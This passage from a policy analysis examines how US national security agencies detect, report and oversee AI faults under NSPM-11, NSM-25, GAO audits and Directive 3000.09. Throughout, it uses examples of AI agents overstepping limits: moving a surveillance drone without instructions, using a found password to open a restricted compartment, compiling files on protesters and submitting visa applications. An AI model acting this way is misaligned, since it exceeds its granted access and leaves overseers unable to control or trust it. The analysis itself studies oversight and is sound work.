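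The memorandum defines steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour so that it pursues a given set of objectives. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, published two assessments of the memorandum on 9 June, by Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*. Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, takes the term to mean that a system is "steerable to the commander's intent". That would be a more useful standard than the memorandum's, which refers only to objectives. The agent that moved the drone was pursuing its assigned objective of finding the best way to move it, but it went wrong by acting on the answer. A system could therefore meet the memorandum's definition and still do things its commander would have forbidden.

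The accountability clause covers less than its title suggests. It makes commanders, directors and agency heads responsible for ensuring that "these obligations" are met, and the obligations in the preceding sentences concern free speech, ideological bias, surveillance, civil liberties and privacy. The clause would plainly apply to a model that searched Americans' messages without authority, but on its face it would not apply to one that invented a source or slowly got worse at finding vehicles, although other rules might.

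In the armed forces this gap may matter little, because commanders are responsible for what happens in their units regardless of what NSPM-11 requires. The White House's *Fact Sheet* on the memorandum also treats accountability as a principle for AI adoption in general. But an official who wanted to discipline a commander for ignoring an AI fault would have to use military law or a service regulation, since the clause does not mention faults.

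### Which documents had appeared by December 2026

NSPM-11 left most of the detail to documents that agencies had to write within 90 or 120 days. Several of those documents could affect what happens after an anomaly.

| Document | Who had to produce it | Due in 2026 | What it could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance policy for AI in national security systems | Committee on National Security Systems and the director of OMB | 3 September | "Implementation and reporting requirements" |
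| Classified annex | Not named | 3 September | Rules on sensitive matters |
| Strategy for AI risk management and assurance | Director of National Intelligence, Secretary of Defense and NSA director | 3 October | Minimum security practices for all the agencies |
| Common test methods | Secretary of Defense, through the NSA director, and Director of National Intelligence | 3 October | Shared ways to check a system before and during service |
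| Training curriculum | Director of National Intelligence and Secretary of Defense | 3 October | Staff who know what current models can and cannot do |

Neither these documents nor the revision of Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons, which was also due on 3 September, appear to have become public by December 2026. This does not show that officials missed the deadlines, since some or all of the work may be finished and in use on classified networks. The annex is meant to be secret. Agencies had to submit the test methods to two White House officials for review, and need publish them only "where appropriate". The risk strategy goes to four officials before publication.

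The governance policy matters most for reporting. Once it is issued, each agency has to revise its own rules to match, but NSPM-11 sets no deadline for those revisions. "Reporting requirements" could mean that the policy requires operators to report anomalies, or only that it requires agencies to report how well they are complying. The answer also matters to contractors. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) advised AI providers in June to follow the new policies closely because the government would probably turn the four pillars into contract terms.

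The Pentagon issued one relevant rule in this period, although NSPM-11 had not ordered it. An instruction on software, which took effect on 8 September, makes development teams fully accountable for the security and integrity of code that AI writes or changes for them. A person must review and approve AI-generated changes to functions that are critical to safety or security, and teams must record the models and versions they used, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. This puts the chain-of-command view into practice, because if the code fails, an investigator can find out which team approved it and which model wrote it. The instruction covers only software development, so an analyst who uses an agent to search intelligence files has no equivalent rule to follow.

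### Who would hear of an anomaly

NSPM-11 sets precise reporting rules for contracts. Agencies must end contracts with companies whose conduct repeatedly conflicts with its policies, but agency heads may grant exceptions of up to a year. The agency head must report each exception in writing within 30 days to the Assistant to the President for Science and Technology and the National Security Adviser, and cannot delegate the task.

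The published text of NSPM-11 requires that two of the President's advisers be told when an agency head grants a company an exception, but not when an AI system behaves unexpectedly. If an agency head granted an exception in March and the company's model began to act outside its instructions in April, the advisers would have to be told only about the exception.

The Pentagon has already written a rule of this kind in Hegseth's memo on counter-drone equipment. Every approval hurdle must have a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for taking disputes higher. A commander whose request is refused must receive a signed explanation, and a copy goes to the task force that coordinates counter-drone work. If the approving official does not answer within 30 days, the requester must notify the Secretary's front office, ExecutiveGov reports. The same rule could apply to an operator whose anomaly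 report gets no answer, and it would keep the matter inside the chain of command.

NSPM-11 defines "AI incident response", but none of its published orders uses the term. The unpublished policy and annex may use it, which would explain the definition.

If they do, officials will have to decide whether a definition based on degraded performance and data loss or spillage covers a system that competently does something outside its instructions. A lawyer who wanted to include such cases could cite the memorandum's definition of reliability, the ability of a system to perform as required, without failure, under given conditions. If an agent's requirements include staying within its instructions, an agent that strays from them is no longer performing as required, so its performance has in that sense degraded.

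A lawyer on the other side would have the more natural reading, since the drone agent may have behaved the same way since its first day in use. The agent that found a password and opened a closed compartment is a closer case, because "spillage" usually means that classified information has reached a place it should not be. But in that example, both people who read the result had access to the compartment. An operator should not have to settle this argument before deciding whether to report the incident.

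Another part of the government has since published a definition that fits these cases much better. On 20 October NSA (2026) announced guidance, written with other agencies, on "SI control incidents". Three weeks earlier, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, the President had ordered agencies to use "Super Intelligence" (SI) in place of "artificial intelligence" in official communications. A control incident happens when an agent takes significant action, with effects in the real world, outside the user's intent. The drone agent clearly fits this definition. So does the agent with the password, since the NSA's examples include agents that exploit a weakness to gain unauthorised access.

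The guidance offers ten practices for handling incidents during AI model evaluations. The NSA calls it particularly important for people who protect national security systems, but organisations do not have to follow it. It is partly meant to help organisations report incidents, although the announcement does not specify who should receive the reports.

The NSA's definition of a control incident would have more force if it became part of the reporting standards for national security systems ordered by NSPM-12, the June memorandum on cybersecurity. The NSA's director was due to recommend thresholds for those standards by 11 August, about ten weeks before the guidance came out. Unless he used the same definition then, or someone adds it later, an operator could have a control incident without a duty to report it.

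### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October the President announced a new body that might receive such reports, the Super Intelligence Force, and put Clayton in charge. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. The Force reports to the President and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

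The Super Intelligence Force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). Part of its job is to review how the government now learns of AI-related breaches, hacks and other incidents, and to recommend improvements under existing authorities, according to a Wall Street Journal account of the charter relayed in Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. The administration evidently thinks the existing channels could be improved.

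Michael is to build a system for AI companies to give the government early warning of breaches, jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safeguards) and other problems. The leaders have told the companies that they will not tolerate "delayed notification". The first case before the Force concerned an Anthropic test model that submitted visa applications, which sounds more like a model acting outside its instructions than malfunctioning. If the system covers such events, it will be broader than NSPM-11's definition of an incident.

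The planned system relies on reports from companies, however, and a company may be the last to learn of a problem on a secret network. An analyst who finds that an AI agent has used someone else's password has no published way to report it to the Force. Her report could reach the Force if her agency's leaders chose to pass it on. Clayton heads the intelligence community and Michael works in the Defense Department, so both are well placed to ask for such reports. Ferguson and Kupor run civilian agencies and would have to show a need to know before reading the details.

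The Justice Department may provide a model. It has set up its own task force as its main point of contact with the Force, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies could each name a similar office and tell operators to use it. The Force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first meeting, according to a White House account that Stan cites from Bloomberg, but an order from the Defense Secretary would be enough within his department.

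For someone who believes in the chain of command, the Force is an awkward body to report to. It answers to the elected President, which fits that view, but it has no command over the units that use AI. A unit's report to the Force could reach the White House before the Secretary of Defense had heard of the problem. Reporting to the Force would also split the White House's records. The science and national security advisers would have the contract exceptions, while the Force, which reports to the chief of staff, would have the companies' incident reports. Unless they shared these records, nobody would see that a company with an exception also had a model that behaved unexpectedly.

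### Whether the chain of command can be trusted with it

Readers of NSPM-11 disagree about how much it changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes a decisive shift from governance first to adoption first. Michael Horowitz, a former deputy assistant secretary of defense, finds more continuity than change between NSPM-11 and NSM-25, the Biden memorandum it replaced. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, told Breaking Defense that he did not see "a dramatic break" and approved of the emphasis on testing, steerability and controllability. These readings are compatible because the standards for a good system are similar to the old ones, but an official who wants to slow a system down now has to work against the policy's stated aim.

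Horowitz supports the memorandum's central idea that humans should remain responsible for military AI, and notes that experts from both parties have argued for this for years. But he has doubts about the people in charge. In his view, the White House has behaved as if executive power had no limits, and human accountability works only if those who enforce it respect institutional checks and balances. He therefore wants Congress to keep a close watch.

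Nguyen is more favourable. He argues that the government depends on technology it did not build and cannot easily replace, and that NSPM-11 sensibly manages this dependence by using contracts to demand systems that the government can test before deployment, monitor in use and cut off when they go wrong. But he thinks the memorandum leaves open whether the company, the executive's own lawyers, the courts or Congress decides what counts as lawful use. He would give that authority to Congress and have it write the main safeguards into law. The privacy group EPIC is harsher, writing in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum pays "lip service" to constitutional rights.

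The administration had answered such doubts before any of these critics wrote. The White House fact sheet calls civil liberties and constitutional protections "non-negotiable" and traces responsibility from the American people through their elected President to the warfighter. It also promises annual reviews of key guidance. On this view, the President himself is the check because he answers to voters, and another layer of reviewers would only weaken his control.

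That answer depends on the President and the voters finding out what went wrong. Voters cannot judge what happens on a classified network, and NSPM-11 creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so in practice the pressure on a commander has to come from superiors, who know mainly what the commander tells them. An officer who will take the blame for an AI system's mistakes has a reason to fix them, but also a reason to play them down, for example by reporting an agent's break-in as a badly stored password. Horowitz worries about leaders who ignore the rules, but this problem would remain even if the President and the Secretary followed every rule.

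## The view that dedicated officials and review boards should watch AI

Even a commander who has no wish to play down an AI system's faults may be too busy to notice them. People who worry about this want officials whose job is to look for faults, and boards that review AI systems before and after they enter service. The commander would still decide what to do in the unit, but someone else would know that something had gone wrong.

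Some faults stay hidden unless somebody measures for them. For example, a program that counts vehicles in images may miss more of them each week as snow covers the ground. To detect this, someone has to count the vehicles in a sample of images, compare the result with the program's count, and repeat the check often enough to see a trend. Analysts who rely on the program will not complain, because they never see the vehicles it missed. A commander in the middle of an operation is unlikely to assign anyone to do this.

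Other faults look trivial to a single unit. If an AI agent logs in with a password it found, the unit sees one odd log entry, but an official who sees the same entry from six units can tell that the agent does this repeatedly. The armed forces already apply this reasoning to accidents. Squadron commanders are responsible for safe flying, but each service also has a safety centre that collects reports from all its squadrons.

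Commanders may also need training to recognise a fault. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Military Times that warfighters will decide when to deploy AI-enabled systems, so they need to understand the systems' limits and not default to a machine's judgement.

### The NSM-25 framework

The Biden administration made the fullest attempt to create such officials across the national security agencies. Its *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security*, issued with NSM-25, covered AI already in service as well as new systems. It prohibited agencies from using AI with the intent or purpose of doing any of nine things:

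- profiling or tracking people solely because they exercise their constitutional rights
- unlawfully suppressing free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantaging people because of their ethnicity, sex, religion or similar traits
- inferring someone's emotional state, except for a lawful and justified reason such as the health of consenting staff
- inferring religion, ethnicity, sexual orientation or political identity from biometric data alone
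- estimating civilian casualties before an attack without rigorous testing and oversight by trained staff
- making the final decision on a person's immigration status
- issuing intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader
- removing the human from actions critical to a President's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons

Some of these prohibitions were conditional. An agency could use AI to estimate casualties, for example, if it had tested the system thoroughly and trained staff oversaw the estimates. The prohibitions also depended on what officials intended. An AI agent asked to summarise news of a protest might, unprompted, start compiling files on the protesters. In that case, no official would have had the forbidden purpose, at least until someone found the files and let the agent continue.

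The framework let agencies put AI to "high-impact" uses if they took precautions. A use was high-impact if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision or action that could create or worsen significant risks to national security, international norms, rights or safety. The framework presumed a use was high-impact if the AI controlled or significantly influenced certain activities, including using biometrics alone to track people in real time for military action, classifying someone as a terrorist or an insider threat, and designing or handling dangerous chemical, biological or nuclear materials. The list also included malicious software that rewrites itself without human oversight and finished intelligence analysis produced by AI alone. Directive 3000.09 continued to govern autonomous weapons.

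From late April 2025, an agency had to follow minimum practices before it used high-impact AI. It had to assess the risks, including how the system might fail, and could not use the system unless the benefits meaningfully outweighed the remaining risks. It had to test the system in a realistic setting and, where practicable, have someone not directly involved in its development evaluate it. Operators needed training in how the system was expected to fail. Once the system was in use, the agency had to monitor it regularly and have people review it periodically. An agency that classed the vehicle finder as high-impact would have had to test and monitor it in this way.

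The framework also created or confirmed three sets of overseers. Each agency had to have a chief AI officer and an AI governance board within 60 days. The chief AI officer, or someone the officer chose, chaired the board. Its members came from the agency's legal, budget, privacy, cybersecurity and mission staffs, among others. The board had to meet as often as necessary to evaluate "on a continual basis" whether AI was performing as intended. Separate oversight officials, responsible for matters such as privacy, civil liberties and safety, reported directly to the agency head or the principal deputy.

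### What the framework required agencies to report

| Matter | Sender | Recipient | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granting or revoking a waiver of a minimum practice | Chief AI officer | Agency leadership, then the department head and the National Security Adviser | Immediately for agency leadership, three days for the others |
| Number of waivers, in total and still active | Secretary of Defense, Director of National Intelligence and other department heads | The public | Yearly |
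| Inventory of high-impact uses and their risks | Agency | National Security Adviser | Yearly |
| Changes to high-impact uses and their minimum practices | Agency | National Security Adviser | None |
| Unsafe, anomalous, inappropriate or prohibited uses | Operators and other staff | "Appropriate agency channels" | None |
| Misuse found through monitoring | Privacy and civil liberties officer or equivalent | Agency leadership, the chief AI officer and, where relevant, the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Adviser | None |
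| Oversight work on AI | Privacy and civil liberties officer or other oversight official | At least the agency head, and the public as far as secrecy allowed | At least yearly |

A chief AI officer could waive a minimum practice for a particular AI application for up to a year, and could renew the waiver. The officer first had to determine in writing that following the practice would increase risks to privacy, civil liberties or safety, unacceptably impede critical operations, or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. Officers could not delegate this power or use it to waive any of the nine prohibitions.

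The framework set a three-day deadline for telling the National Security Adviser that an agency had skipped a test, but no deadline for telling the adviser that the untested system had then misbehaved. NSPM-11's rule on contract exceptions has the same imbalance.

The provision on anomalies was also weaker than it looks. It required agencies to maintain processes and protections for staff who wanted to report, but it did not require staff to report anything. It was one of the minimum practices, which agencies had to follow only for high-impact AI and AI that affected federal personnel. It also covered anomalous "uses", a word that suggests a person doing something with a system. If an agent had moved a surveillance drone without instructions, the officer using it could have argued that this was an anomalous use, but her supervisor could have answered that she had used the agent normally.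 The provision on misuse had the same problem. "AI incidents" appeared only in a list of tasks that agencies should consider giving their oversight officials.

An analyst who found a worrying log entry would have been better off under the framework than under the rules published since. She could have gone to an official outside her line of command whose duties included AI oversight. Agencies were also supposed to consider procedures for anonymous complaints and to update their whistleblower protections so that staff could report AI that improperly harmed civil liberties, privacy or safety.

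### What replaced each part

NSPM-11 rescinded the framework on 5 June 2026, a little over a year after the minimum practices took effect. NSPM-11's accountability clause covers some of the same subjects as the prohibitions, such as free speech and surveillance, but has no equivalent of the conditions on casualty estimates, the warning on intelligence reports or the rule on nuclear decisions. Other laws and military policies still apply to those activities, but officials no longer have one list that covers every agency.

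The high-impact categories and minimum practices depend on the unpublished governance policy for national security systems. If its drafters follow the civilian rules in M-25-21 closely, testing, impact assessments, independent review and monitoring will return. The inventory may not return, because the civilian rules exempt the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies from their inventory requirement. No published rule has replaced the three-day report on waivers or the yearly public count.

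The officials are harder to remove than the rules. The framework cited two statutes that did not depend on NSM-25, a 2022 statute on AI in the intelligence community and another on privacy and civil liberties officers. The Department of Defense also has its own directive establishing its chief AI officer. Many of these officials probably remain in their posts, but without the common list of duties that the framework gave them.

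### The Defense Department's principles, tenets and pathway

The Department of Defense began writing its own AI rules before the White House did. In February 2020 the Secretary adopted five ethical principles, under which AI should be responsible, with people exercising appropriate judgement and care; equitable, with steps to minimise unintended bias; traceable, so that staff understand the technology and can audit how it was built; reliable, with testing for well-defined uses; and governable. The last principle, which matters most for anomalies, calls for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and to disengage or deactivate a deployed system that shows unintended behaviour. It fits the drone agent better than anything in the framework does, but, like the framework, it does not specify who must be told.

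In May 2021 the Deputy Secretary reaffirmed the principles and added six tenets for putting them into practice: governance, warfighter trust (which includes real-time monitoring), the life cycle of AI products, the validation of requirements, cooperation with allies and others, and the workforce. Alissa Czyz, who directed GAO's review of this work, told NPR, in the article KJZZ carried, that staff understood the tenets to be important, but that they were not rules because they were only in a memo, not a department instruction.

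The Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway of 2022 turned the tenets into 64 lines of effort and assigned each to an organisation. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, the CDAO, the department's AI office, provides central guidance, which the services and defence agencies, known as components, carry out. Each component was to name a responsible AI lead, and this was among the first efforts finished. The leads report their progress and any obstacles to the Responsible AI Working Council, and a problem can go from there to a board of four-star officers and officials, then to the Deputy Secretary. The department therefore already has a reporting route from its components to its leadership. So far this route is used for updates on the Pathway, and using it for anomaly reports would require a new instruction.

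In August 2025 the department moved the office at the centre of this arrangement further from the Secretary, placing it under the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. Its chief had previously reported to the Deputy Secretary. A defence official promised that the move would not create "additional review layers", according to MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm*, which also noted a wave of departures among the office's senior and technical staff. The move may help with reporting, because the under secretary, Emil Michael, is also one of the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, and a warning that reached him could quickly reach the White House.

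The meaning of "responsible AI" has also changed. The department always presented it partly as a way to speed up adoption, reasoning that troops use systems they trust. According to GAO, the department's January 2026 AI strategy "clarified" that responsible AI means using models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. A company's restriction on surveillance, for example, would then count against its model. This change has little bearing on monitoring a system for faults, but officials in charge of responsible AI now have to promote unrestricted models as well as watch them.

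### What GAO found in October 2026

GAO began its review because of a provision in a Senate report on the defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2025. The audit ran from September 2024 to October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), an unsigned but detailed account of the findings. GAO examined the department's guidance, spoke to officials and surveyed ten components: the Army, Navy, Air Force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies that handle intelligence, maps and imagery, and weapons of mass destruction. Each answered questions about one use of AI, such as automatic target recognition or agents.

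EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026) reports that the survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025. It predates the May 2026 agreements that brought frontier models onto classified networks. GAO warned that the ten answers cannot be used to judge how common a problem is across the department. The department had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026 and thought the real total was probably higher.

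The answers were mixed:

- All ten components had taken at least one step to apply the governance tenet to their chosen system.
- Nine had set up oversight bodies in their guidance or begun to, and seven had done the same for oversight activities.
- Six had identified risks in operational use, and four had not.
- Four reported that none of the system's requirements matched the responsible AI tenets.
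- Seven expected continuous monitoring of the system's output after fielding, and three did not know whether there would be any.

Oversight bodies were more common than plans to use them. The three "don't know" answers suggest that having a review board may not ensure that somebody watches the system. The four answers about requirements may matter more in the long run, because requirements set out what a contractor must build. If they omit monitoring, the finished system may not keep the logs an investigator would need.

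In written responses reported in Bot Mutiny, the Marine Corps said the department's responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment, and the Air Force said companies' proprietary models came with too little information about their data, algorithms or characteristics. An overseer on a classified network could therefore lack both these tools and enough information from the developer about the model.

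A 2023 memo had authorised ten responsible AI positions in the central office, including an ethicist, but the office had filled only three by February 2026. Officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest while they restructured. The division has a lot of work for so few people. Its chief's biography, the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Dr. Matthew Kuan Johnson*, credits it with the department's responsible AI toolkit and its policy on generative AI, and says that it leads "red teaming" of frontier models, in which testers try to make a model fail or misbehave. The components have their own leads, who share the work of watching the 378 systems, but the three people in the central office are best placed to notice when two components have the same problem.

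As of April 2026, nearly four years after the Pathway appeared, 29 of its 64 efforts were still incomplete. Minor documents and major testing tools each count as one effort, so this figure is only a rough guide to how much work remains.

The lapse of the Working Council is better evidence, because GAO could ask what had happened without it. The council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. CDAO officials blamed other priorities, including guidance on generative AI and work on government-wide risk management. Four components told GAO that they had problems during the gap that collaboration could have eased. The Air Force, for example, struggled to learn how other components worked while building its own governance structure, and Joint Staff officials had trouble coordinating work under the Pathway. These were problems of policy and organisation, and none of the published examples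 involves a malfunction that went unreported because the council was not meeting.

GAO recommended that the CDAO address the division's need for staff and give the council a charter that sets its members' duties and how often it meets. The Pathway had already called for a charter in 2022. The department agreed to both recommendations by email. KJZZ reports that it had carried out neither by 22 October and did not answer when NPR asked when it would. The department's agreement to "address" staffing does not commit it to hiring, and officials had just told the auditors they did not expect to hire.

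Several of these weaknesses are old. In 2022 GAO found that the Defense Department's inventory of AI left out classified activities, so overseers had an incomplete list of the systems that were also hidden from outsiders. The department has also been slow to share what it learns. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found in April that neither Defense nor Homeland Security policies required staff to collect lessons from buying AI. One office could find that a product was hard to monitor, and another could buy it the next year without knowing this. In October GAO asked Congress to consider ordering the Defense Department to act on two earlier recommendations, which would settle who is responsible for collaboration on AI and who must identify the AI workforce, and by when.

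### A chief AI officer who can waive prohibitions

In September 2026, the Department of Homeland Security revised Directive 139-08, giving its chief AI officer much more power. According to MeriTalk, the officer may now waive "any requirement" of the directive and the policies under it, "including prohibited uses of AI at DHS". The directive covers AI throughout the department, including its intelligence units and national security systems, except in the inspector general's office.

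To grant a waiver, the officer must coordinate with relevant officials, consider the circumstances and record the technical and operational reasons. A waiver cannot override a law, a regulation or a government-wide policy. The department prohibits relying solely on AI output for arrests, searches, seizures, civil penalties or the denial of benefits, but that prohibition is in the directive, so the officer could waive it where no higher rule forbids the practice.

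The limit on overriding government-wide policy would have restricted waivers more a few months earlier. The NSM-25 framework covered Homeland Security, so the department's chief AI officer could not have waived the nine prohibitions for a national security system. That restraint ended in June, and the new governance policy may or may not restore it. The conditions that MeriTalk describes also lack the framework's one-year limit. They don't require a report to the National Security Adviser within three days either, so a waiver might not be disclosed outside the department.

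The same revision gives the chief AI officer and designated officials in the department's components a power that overseers often lack. They can approve uses of AI and require staff to retire those that violate the directive. If an agent kept opening files outside its task, the officer could order staff to end that use without first persuading its manager. Whether this strengthens oversight depends on whether the officer more often approves uses or orders them retired, and the public may have no way to find out.

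### Paperwork without power

Critics of review offices think they slow everyone down and stop very little. In a speech at SpaceX in January, Secretary Hegseth complained of "staffing and committee cycles measured in months and years". He argued that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment", KJZZ reports. The GAO findings support the harsher criticism that these offices stop very little. The department had principles, tenets, a pathway and a council, but monitoring was still uncertain for three of the ten systems. Representative Don Bacon, a Republican from Nebraska, told a hearing in May 2025 that the department has plenty of principals but often too little clarity about "who is responsible for what", according to Military Times.

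The NSM-25 framework had a related flaw, in that it required a chief AI officer to remove barriers to AI and advocate its benefits while also overseeing compliance. The same officer could carry out the independent evaluation of a system, waive the practices it had failed to meet and chair the board that received the evaluation. Separate oversight officials could object, but their role was to advise and report, and they had no explicit power to suspend a system. A fault could therefore continue even after they had fully documented it.

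An office with a stronger legal basis can also lose its staff. Congress created the post of Director of Operational Test and Evaluation by statute to check whether major weapons work in realistic conditions, but the law did not guarantee the office enough people to do the work. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office cut from 126 authorised civilian positions to 30 and ended its contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. His memo projected savings of $300 million a year. By February 2026 the office was overseeing 15 of about 110 active programmes on a fast-track purchasing route. Its staff warned that the services could use such routes to avoid tests required by law.

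Defenders of these offices argue that oversight is compatible with performance. "Responsible AI should be considered the same as operationally effective AI," Daniels told Military Times, since testing shows whether a system works well as well as whether it is safe. GAO similarly argues to the department that more staff would help it adopt AI faster. In a letter of 21 September, Democratic senators Jack Reed, Mark Warner and Chris Coons expressed concern that agencies had put adoption and "experimentation" ahead of effective governance.

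Defenders can also say that nobody has given dedicated oversight a fair trial. An office with three of its ten staff, or a council that does not meet, shows what happens when leaders neglect oversight. This reasonably excuses the poor results, but defenders who say it concede part of the objection, because the leaders who can neglect an office are the ones whose systems it is supposed to watch. No public example yet shows one of these boards catching a fault in a fielded AI system that the commander had missed, but this is only weak evidence against them because successes on classified networks might never become public.

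Hegseth's complaint about delay applies to boards that approve systems, not to an official who receives anomaly reports. Such an official can be useful without the power to stop anything, if reports arrive automatically and someone with that power gets a copy. The department could add this role to the existing network of responsible AI leads with a single instruction. A staff of three could not investigate every report, but they could notice when several units described the same agent.

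## Senior review of autonomous weapons before they are fielded

Supporters of advance review argue that senior officials must know an autonomous weapon's limits before anyone uses it. If an AI agent misuses passwords in six units, an official who collects reports can warn the seventh, but a weapon that picks its own targets may leave no time for a warning. If it mistakes a bus for a missile launcher, it can fire within seconds and kill people before anyone reports the mistake. Other weapons with the same software may repeat the error before anyone with the power to ground them hears of it.

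United States policy has called for senior review before fielding since 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09. A later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, approved the current text in January 2023. According to Breaking Defense, her revision added a flowchart and a working group to guide weapon developers through the review, but no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revised directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security risks. The directive regulates how the Defense Department approves autonomous weapons but does not ban any.

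### What counts as an autonomous weapon

AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), an unofficial copy of the directive, distinguishes autonomous from semi-autonomous weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It still counts as autonomous if an operator watches it and can override it. A semi-autonomous weapon is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

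A specific group can be a particular formation of enemy tanks, but not all tanks of a particular model. A drone is therefore semi-autonomous if it is sent to destroy three tanks that an operator has marked, and autonomous if it is sent to find and destroy any tank of a particular model in a valley.

The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines, unguided munitions, munitions that an operator steers by hand, or anything that is not a weapon system. It therefore does not cover the surveillance drone in the earlier example, which an AI agent moved without instructions, because the drone was unarmed.

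Four kinds of weapon must meet the directive's design and testing requirements but do not need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles, ships and aircraft with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels
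- weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The two exemptions for defensive weapons cover only weapons that select equipment, not people, as targets. But equipment includes crewed aircraft, and the exemption for defending bases appears to cover air-defence systems such as the Patriot, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003.

The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the department intends to use them. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Anduril's Altius drones. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final decision to attack. A weapon like this could skip senior review if the department intended to use it only with an operator making that decision, and a change of settings or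 orders could later make it autonomous. The directive therefore requires combatant commanders to get approval before using or modifying exempt weapons in ways that fall outside the exemptions.

The service or agency that develops a weapon is responsible for submitting it for review. Department rules must require a written record of any decision that a weapon is exempt, and the working group will advise on whether a weapon is exempt if a service asks. A service that wrongly classed its weapon as exempt might never submit it to the senior officials.

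### Who signs and what they must find

Weapons outside the exemptions need approval twice, each time from three officials.

| | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Who must approve | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff | Under Secretary for Policy, Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
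| Human judgement | The design allows commanders and operators to exercise appropriate levels of judgement over the use of force | Demonstrations show that the weapon, its controls, doctrine and training allow this |
| Limits on attacks | The weapon keeps to the intended time and area, or else stops or asks the operator; the design and planned use account for risks to non-targets | No separate finding |
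| Failures | The design minimises their probability and consequences | Safety and cybersecurity measures are in place, with monitoring for changes in environment, data and use |
| Testing | Plans exist for tests under realistic conditions | Tests assess the weapon under those conditions and show that staff can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour |
| Operators | No separate finding | They have adequate training, and controls they can readily understand |
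| AI | Plans exist to follow the department's ethical principles and its Responsible AI Pathway | The use of AI will be consistent with both |
| Law | Preliminary legal review | Completed legal review |

Fielding means operational use, even of a prototype, but excludes tests, exercises and experiments. Emil Michael, who helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, is also Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. In that role, he approves weapons before development but has no vote on fielding them.

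Under the directive, "minimising" failures means reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting mission objectives. The directive sets no figure for what is acceptable, and officials can approve a weapon that could be made safer. When they approve one, they accept some risk that it will hit the wrong target, and the soundness of their decision depends on how accurately that risk was estimated.

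Some of the support for these findings is weak. The AI findings refer to a Pathway that the department had not completed by April 2026. The standards for operational testing come from the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose staff Hegseth had cut sharply. A Pentagon spokesperson told DefenseScoop that the department could not comment on the review of any particular weapon (*After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023), so the public cannot judge the results or know whether the officials have ever rejected a weapon.

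In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary may waive the senior review at the request of the Vice Chairman or any of the three under secretaries. The directive does not define urgency or set an expiry date for a waiver. A waiver covers only the senior review, so the separate testing and design requirements still apply. The department must now notify Congress of any waiver, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

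### The directive does not require a human in the loop

The directive does not require a human in the loop when the military uses autonomous capabilities, though many people believe it does. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out before the 2023 revision that the phrase "human in the loop" did not appear in department policy, and the revision did not add it. In June 2026 a Defense Department official still told NOTUS, in *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop."

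The standard is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service explains that people must be involved in decisions about how, when, where and why to use a weapon, but need not control it manually. For example, a commander could exercise judgment by sending an autonomous drone to a stretch of sea where only enemy warships are sailing and limiting its flight to two hours, without choosing any individual ship. A 2018 government paper called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level of judgment varies with the weapon and the circumstances.

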